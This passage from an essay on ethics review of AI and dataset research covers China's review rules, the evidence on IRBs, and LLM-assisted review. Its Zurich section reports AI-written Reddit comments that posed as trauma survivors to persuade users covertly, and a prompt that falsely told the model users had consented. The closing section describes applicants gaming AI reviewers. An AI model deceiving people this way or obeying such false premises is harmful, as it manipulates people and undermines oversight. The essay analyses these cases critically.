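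The committee must include experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law, and members from different categories have to attend each meeting. The committee must also consider whether the team chose its training data reasonably and took steps to prevent discrimination.

In China, an organisation without a suitable committee must send its plan to a service centre, roughly the equivalent of an independent board. Local authorities or ministries may set up these centres within existing organisations. The centres must have qualified full-time staff, submit annual reports and accept government supervision. A centre may not carry out both the first and the second review of the same project. The applicant's organisation chooses the centre and might look for a lenient one, but a centre that approved every plan would be accountable to a government official.

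The committee or centre normally has 30 days to approve a plan, require changes or refuse it. A team that disagrees has three working days to appeal, but only to the body that made the decision. Two members can review a low-risk plan, and it goes to a full meeting if either has doubts. After approval, the committee must generally check the project at least every 12 months, and it can suspend or end the work.

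Some high-risk work needs a second review by experts whom the government organises. The list has three entries:

- systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health
- models and applications that can influence public opinion or mobilise people
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations that involve risks to safety or health

The experts examine the first committee's opinion and reply within 30 days, and the committee bases its final decision on their view. Follow-up checks take place at least every six months. The second review may be unnecessary if the system must already pass another official process that includes ethical requirements, such as the one for generative AI services.

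The second entry shows that these committees also serve purposes other than protecting individuals. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, a Georgetown University research centre's translation of the earlier draft, describes one purpose as ensuring that technology does not undermine the social order led by the Communist Party. Participants benefit when a committee is independent of the company, but a committee with this duty depends on the state. It might protect volunteers well and still refuse a dataset because it could help people criticise the government.

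Enforcement is also uncertain. The measures contain no penalties of their own, as SESEC points out, and rely on existing laws on data, cybersecurity and personal information. The emotion videos would probably need only the first review, since the list covers the development of systems and a dataset is not yet a system. If the company later used the videos to build headsets that monitor and try to improve workers' moods, the list's first entry might well apply. Government-appointed experts would then have to examine a plan that a US company could approve by itself.

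## Does ethics review protect people? The evidence

A second review could delay those headsets by a month or more. Ethics committees have existed for half a century, but there is still little evidence on whether their reviews make people safer.

### What researchers can measure

Volunteers mostly care whether review prevents harm. Researchers more often study things that are easier to count.

| Measure | What a researcher could count | Why the count can mislead |
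|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented | Injuries, leaks or misuse, with and without review | Boards see the riskier projects |
| Quality of consent | What people can explain after signing | People can understand a bad plan perfectly well |
| Consistency | Different boards' decisions on one plan | Boards can agree and all be wrong |
| Quality of deliberation | Which approval criteria members discuss | Members may settle a point on paper before they meet |
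| Delay and cost | Days to approval, hours of staff time | Some of the time may improve the plan |

*A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (Abbott and Grady, 2011) covered 43 studies of US boards. Most were about how boards were organised, how they worked and how much their decisions varied. How well boards protect people remained an open question, and 14 years later a review of board membership by Tumilty and colleagues found a similar gap.

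It is hard to measure whether ethics review protects people, mainly because there is no comparison group. Researchers can't leave half of all federally funded studies unreviewed to create one. Comparing reviewed projects with exempt ones might make review look dangerous, because exempt projects are supposed to be safer. Companies that skip review probably differ in other ways from those that seek it, and they rarely publish their mistakes.

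Serious harm may also be too rare for a small study to show whether review reduces it. Suppose one in 100 unreviewed projects seriously harmed someone, and review halved that rate. A trial would need about 4,700 projects in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

Harm from datasets is hard to count, since a volunteer whose face helped to train a surveillance system may never find out. Researchers could instead measure more direct effects of review. A company with more dataset plans than its committee can handle could choose by lottery which ones to review. It could then hire someone to try to identify people in every finished dataset, reviewed or not, and ask the volunteers what they thought they had agreed to.

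### One plan, 43 sites

The best-known study of consistency in ethics review, *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006), came out of a project to observe how 43 primary care clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs worked. Lee Green and colleagues needed approval for each site and had designed the project to qualify for expedited review. Ten sites gave it expedited review and 31 required a full meeting. One site exempted it, although it did not qualify, and one rejected it as too risky.

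Approval took between 52 and 798 days, with a median of 286, and the team spent about 4,680 staff hours on it. Three quarters of the sites required at least one resubmission, mostly for changes to the wording of the consent form. Only 12 percent asked for changes to the study's procedures or substance. Twelve sites requested provisions that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

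A local board may know something about its patients that others don't, but that can hardly explain why the same observational study was exempt at one of these clinics and forbidden at another, when all of them belonged to one federal health system. US institutions are now generally required to use a single board for a joint project, which has removed much of the duplication. The rule doesn't improve the board's judgement, and any mistake it makes now applies at every site.

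Green and colleagues could show that boards disagreed, but not which of them were right. Goldman and Katz came closer in an older experiment, reported in 1982. They sent university boards three medical research plans with deliberate ethical and methodological flaws. The 22 boards that took part applied inconsistent standards to the ethics, the methods and the consent forms.

### What boards discuss

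Lidz and colleagues also checked which of the Common Rule's criteria boards discussed. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* summarises the results for 104 reviews by 20 panels. The panels consistently discussed the consent form and asked for changes to it in 88 percent of cases. In half of the reviews, they did not compare risks and benefits. In 21 percent of reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, they did not discuss ways to reduce that risk.

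Weighing risks against benefits is the judgement that most needs a committee, so it is odd that it comes up in meetings half as often as one might expect, while committees nearly always correct the consent form. Reviewers may have dealt with risks and benefits in writing, so a meeting that doesn't discuss them is not proof of neglect.

Review boards' attention to consent forms has often not made the forms readable. In 2003 Michael Paasche-Orlow and colleagues examined the sample consent text that US medical schools' boards gave to researchers. Among boards that had set a reading level, the sample text averaged 2.8 school grades above it. In 2004 James Flory and Ezekiel Emanuel reviewed 42 trials of ways to improve participants' understanding and found that longer conversations seemed to work better than improved forms or videos. A board reviewing the emotion recordings might therefore do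 more good by asking who will talk to the volunteers, and for how long, than by correcting the form again.

### Committees and AI projects

Research on how committees handle AI consists largely of interviews and literature reviews. Bouhouita-Guermech, Gogognon and Bélisle-Pipon (2023), in *Specific challenges posed by artificial intelligence in research ethics*, screened 657 articles from 2016 to 2021 and kept 28. These often described boards as lacking the knowledge and tools to assess AI projects. Swiss committee members gave Ferretti and colleagues a similar account. These findings concern how well prepared boards are, and a poorly prepared board may still stop a bad plan.

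Applicants can also overlook risks. *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use* (Samuel, Chubb and Derrick, 2021) reports interviews with 18 researchers in the UK and Canada who applied AI to population health. When asked about ethics in their own work, they talked mostly about data privacy, storage and access. One had no serious concerns, mainly because the data were anonymised. They knew that AI raised wider social questions, but tended to treat these as separate from the ethics of their research. The interviewees were volunteers in one field, so the result may not hold elsewhere. If it does, a committee that relies on a team's own account of the risks will hear little about harm to groups, because the team will mostly discuss data protection.

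Later work has added more evidence of the same kind. *Exploring the operational challenges of navigating ethical oversight* is an interview study of health research committees in Tanzania, with questions adapted from a toolkit for assessing what committees need. In its 2026 report, WHO concluded that committees lack the resources for their present duties and that a wider mandate might overwhelm them. It proposes that they share the work with funders, journals, data access committees and perhaps new bodies. This is a sensible division of labour, but nobody has shown that the other bodies protect people better.

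### The case against review

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thought the whole system of ethics review was a mistake. In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), the fullest statement of that view, he argued that review boards clearly delay, distort and discourage research that could save lives, while their benefit to the people studied is doubtful. He did not think better training would fix this, because he believed boards lack the clear rules, fair procedures and accountability that good regulation needs.

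One of his examples was a trial of vitamin A for newborn babies in intensive care. One board rejected it because it considered the benefits already proven, so withholding the vitamin would be wrong. Another rejected it because too little was known about the effects. Doctors at these hospitals could already choose whether to give the vitamin and keep records on both groups of babies, but they needed a board's permission to compare the groups.

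Product testing is a close parallel to dataset work. A company may change its product for millions of users and keep whatever makes them stay longest, but a university that wants to publish a comparison has to apply to its review board. Review protects nobody if it discourages only the version the public would learn from.

Schneider's complaint about accountability is also serious. A board does not have to follow its earlier decisions or publish its reasons. The ban on overruling its refusals protects the volunteers in the emotion project, but it would leave the partners with no way to appeal if a board refused a harmless plan for a silly reason.

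Defenders of review reply that its main effect goes unrecorded. A researcher who knows that a board will read her plan may drop the bereavement task before she applies, and the minutes then show only an easy approval. On this view, perhaps only a small share of sites wanted substantive changes from Green's team because the team had prepared well. The reply is plausible, but review can also deter good research. Someone with a useful idea for a study of prisoners may not bother to apply, and that goes unrecorded too. Since neither side can count what people never proposed, the argument cannot settle whether review does more good than harm.

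Defenders also argue that people volunteer for research because they trust it, and that this trust depends on someone outside the team having reviewed the plan. The men at Tuskegee trusted the researchers themselves, which is a fair reason to want an outside check. But approval alone does not secure trust. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a team, led by Minna Lyons of Liverpool John Moores University, that reported ethical approval in a paper but retracted it after complaints from the community they had studied.

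Schneider argued persuasively that review boards cause delay and are inconsistent. His conclusion that they should be abolished was less persuasive, because boards may protect people even though the evidence that they do is weak.

### What carries over to datasets

The findings on delay and consistency apply fairly well to dataset projects, because Green's study, like most of them, involved no treatment. The evidence on consent forms probably applies too. Schneider's argument about lives lost to delay applies to some datasets, such as scans for detecting tumours, but releasing the emotion videos in the autumn instead of the spring is very unlikely to cause any deaths.

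If one person in 10,000 suffers serious harm from a public face dataset, the expected number harmed among 200 volunteers is 0.02, and a board could fairly call the risk small. Among a million people whose photographs a team has scraped, the expected number is 100. Yet the volunteers' project probably gets a full review, while the scraped one may be exempt or not count as human-subjects research at all. A dataset team that wanted to focus its effort where it expected the most harm would review the scraped project more closely than the volunteers' one.

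Punishing researchers after something goes wrong, the alternative to reviewing their plans, also works less well when datasets are large. A patient injured in a trial knows whom to sue, but someone in a scraped dataset may not know which of a hundred companies used her picture. Her loss may also be too small to justify a lawsuit, even when the combined loss to everyone in the dataset is large. This is a reason to check plans for such datasets beforehand, though not necessarily to have an IRB do it.

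### The Zurich experiment

A case at the University of Zurich showed what can happen when an ethics committee sees a problem but cannot require a remedy. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers used AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Readers did not know that software had written the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of these comments from 33 accounts.

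The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed found that 43 percent of the comments claimed an identity and 65 percent appealed to personal experience, which the software did not have. For some comments, other AI models first inferred a user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from old posts. The users had not consented, but according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the model's instructions stated that they had given informed consent and that the model need not worry about ethics or privacy.

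The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand and called it exceptionally challenging. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The spokesperson added that such assessments are recommendations and "not legally binding".

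The forum banned AI-generated comments, so an experiment that posted them could not comply fully with the rules. Taken literally, the third recommendation therefore meant that the experiment should not go ahead. A committee with the power to refuse would have had to say this explicitly, but this one gave advice, and the researchers went ahead. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that they later apologised for breaking the rule but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it.

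The researchers told the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, saying the risks were minimal and the insights important. The researchers then decided not to publish.

Opinions differ on how much harm the experiment did. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University thought the experiment had damaged the forum itself, since people who suspect they are arguing with software may stop taking part. Nobody seems to have measured either kind of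 harm, but Gilbert's point is convincing, and checking individual comments would not have prevented the damage she describes.

In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst set out what she would have checked when reviewing the study. Her conditions for research without consent resemble the US conditions for waiving it, but she added that the knowledge must be worth the intrusion and that people must be able to withdraw their data afterwards. She would also have required the moderators' permission, much as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. She thought posing as a trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admitted she might not have foreseen it.

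Her admission suggests that committees need to follow up on the studies they approve, as well as have the power to refuse them. A committee could have done this by asking to see the first 20 comments before allowing any more. The moderators also reported that the researchers had switched from arguments based on general values to arguments tailored to each user without going back to the committee. At Duke, binding approval did not help because the team departed from the plan and nobody checked.

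The committee announced a stricter process that includes coordinating with online communities before an experiment. The University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for applicants dated five months after the scandal, requires researchers who have deceived people to explain the deception as soon as data collection ends. If they collected data covertly, they also need people's written consent to use it. But a team may register a group of studies for up to four years, and the team itself decides whether a change of plan is big enough to need a new application. The guide does not mention platform rules, although the university may deal with them elsewhere.

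### Software as a reviewer

Committees short of time could hand some of the work to AI, and WHO thinks some members probably already use commercial chatbots. The simplest task is checking that an application is complete. A language model could also summarise a long plan, find similar past cases, or compare documents. In the emotion project, it might flag that the consent form mentioned only "sharing with researchers" while the licence let companies download the videos. WHO lists speed and greater consistency among the possible benefits, and members would have more time for difficult questions.

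Tests suggest that models are better at finding information than at judging risk. In a study by Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan, cited by WHO, four general-purpose models gave appropriate information about informed consent when given suitable prompts. They did less well at identifying risks to participants, suggesting ways to reduce them, and deciding whether it was acceptable to give some patients a placebo.

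Reading consent forms is a more limited task. *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse* describes a tool that selects passages from a trial's consent form and uses OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to determine what later uses of the data they allow. Its accuracy averaged between 80 and 82 percent, depending on the length of the passages. That could save an expert time, but it is not accurate enough to replace one. Missing a refusal is also a worse error than missing a permission, because it overrides somebody's choice rather than leaving usable data unused.

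In a pilot study, *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to extract the aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese research plans and consent forms. The researchers state that their tool is for reviewers and not for drafting applications. Both OpenAI models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes at this work.

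Better models will not remove every problem WHO describes. A model may invent facts or leak a confidential research plan. Committee members, particularly those with little training, may defer to its output instead of forming their own judgment. A model that reflects the habits of committees in one country may give poor advice in another. Members also improve research plans by debating them with each other and with the researchers, and WHO does not want software to replace that.

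One proposal is to train specialized models on committees' past decisions. If those decisions resemble the ones Green and colleagues received, the model will learn to send back consent forms for rewording and to treat similar plans differently. Giving every committee the same model would make their decisions more consistent, but its blind spots would affect all of them.

Applicants can use the same tools. WHO warns that they may "game" the review by avoiding phrases that a model would flag. They could keep rewriting an application until their own chatbot finds no problems, without changing their plans. The Zurich researchers' instructions contained a cruder trick, a false assurance that people had consented, and a reviewing model might accept the same sentence in an application. Before relying on such a tool, a board could test it by repeating Goldman and Katz's experiment with two sets of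 plans, one in which the board has planted flaws and another in which it has also used another model to disguise the flaws.
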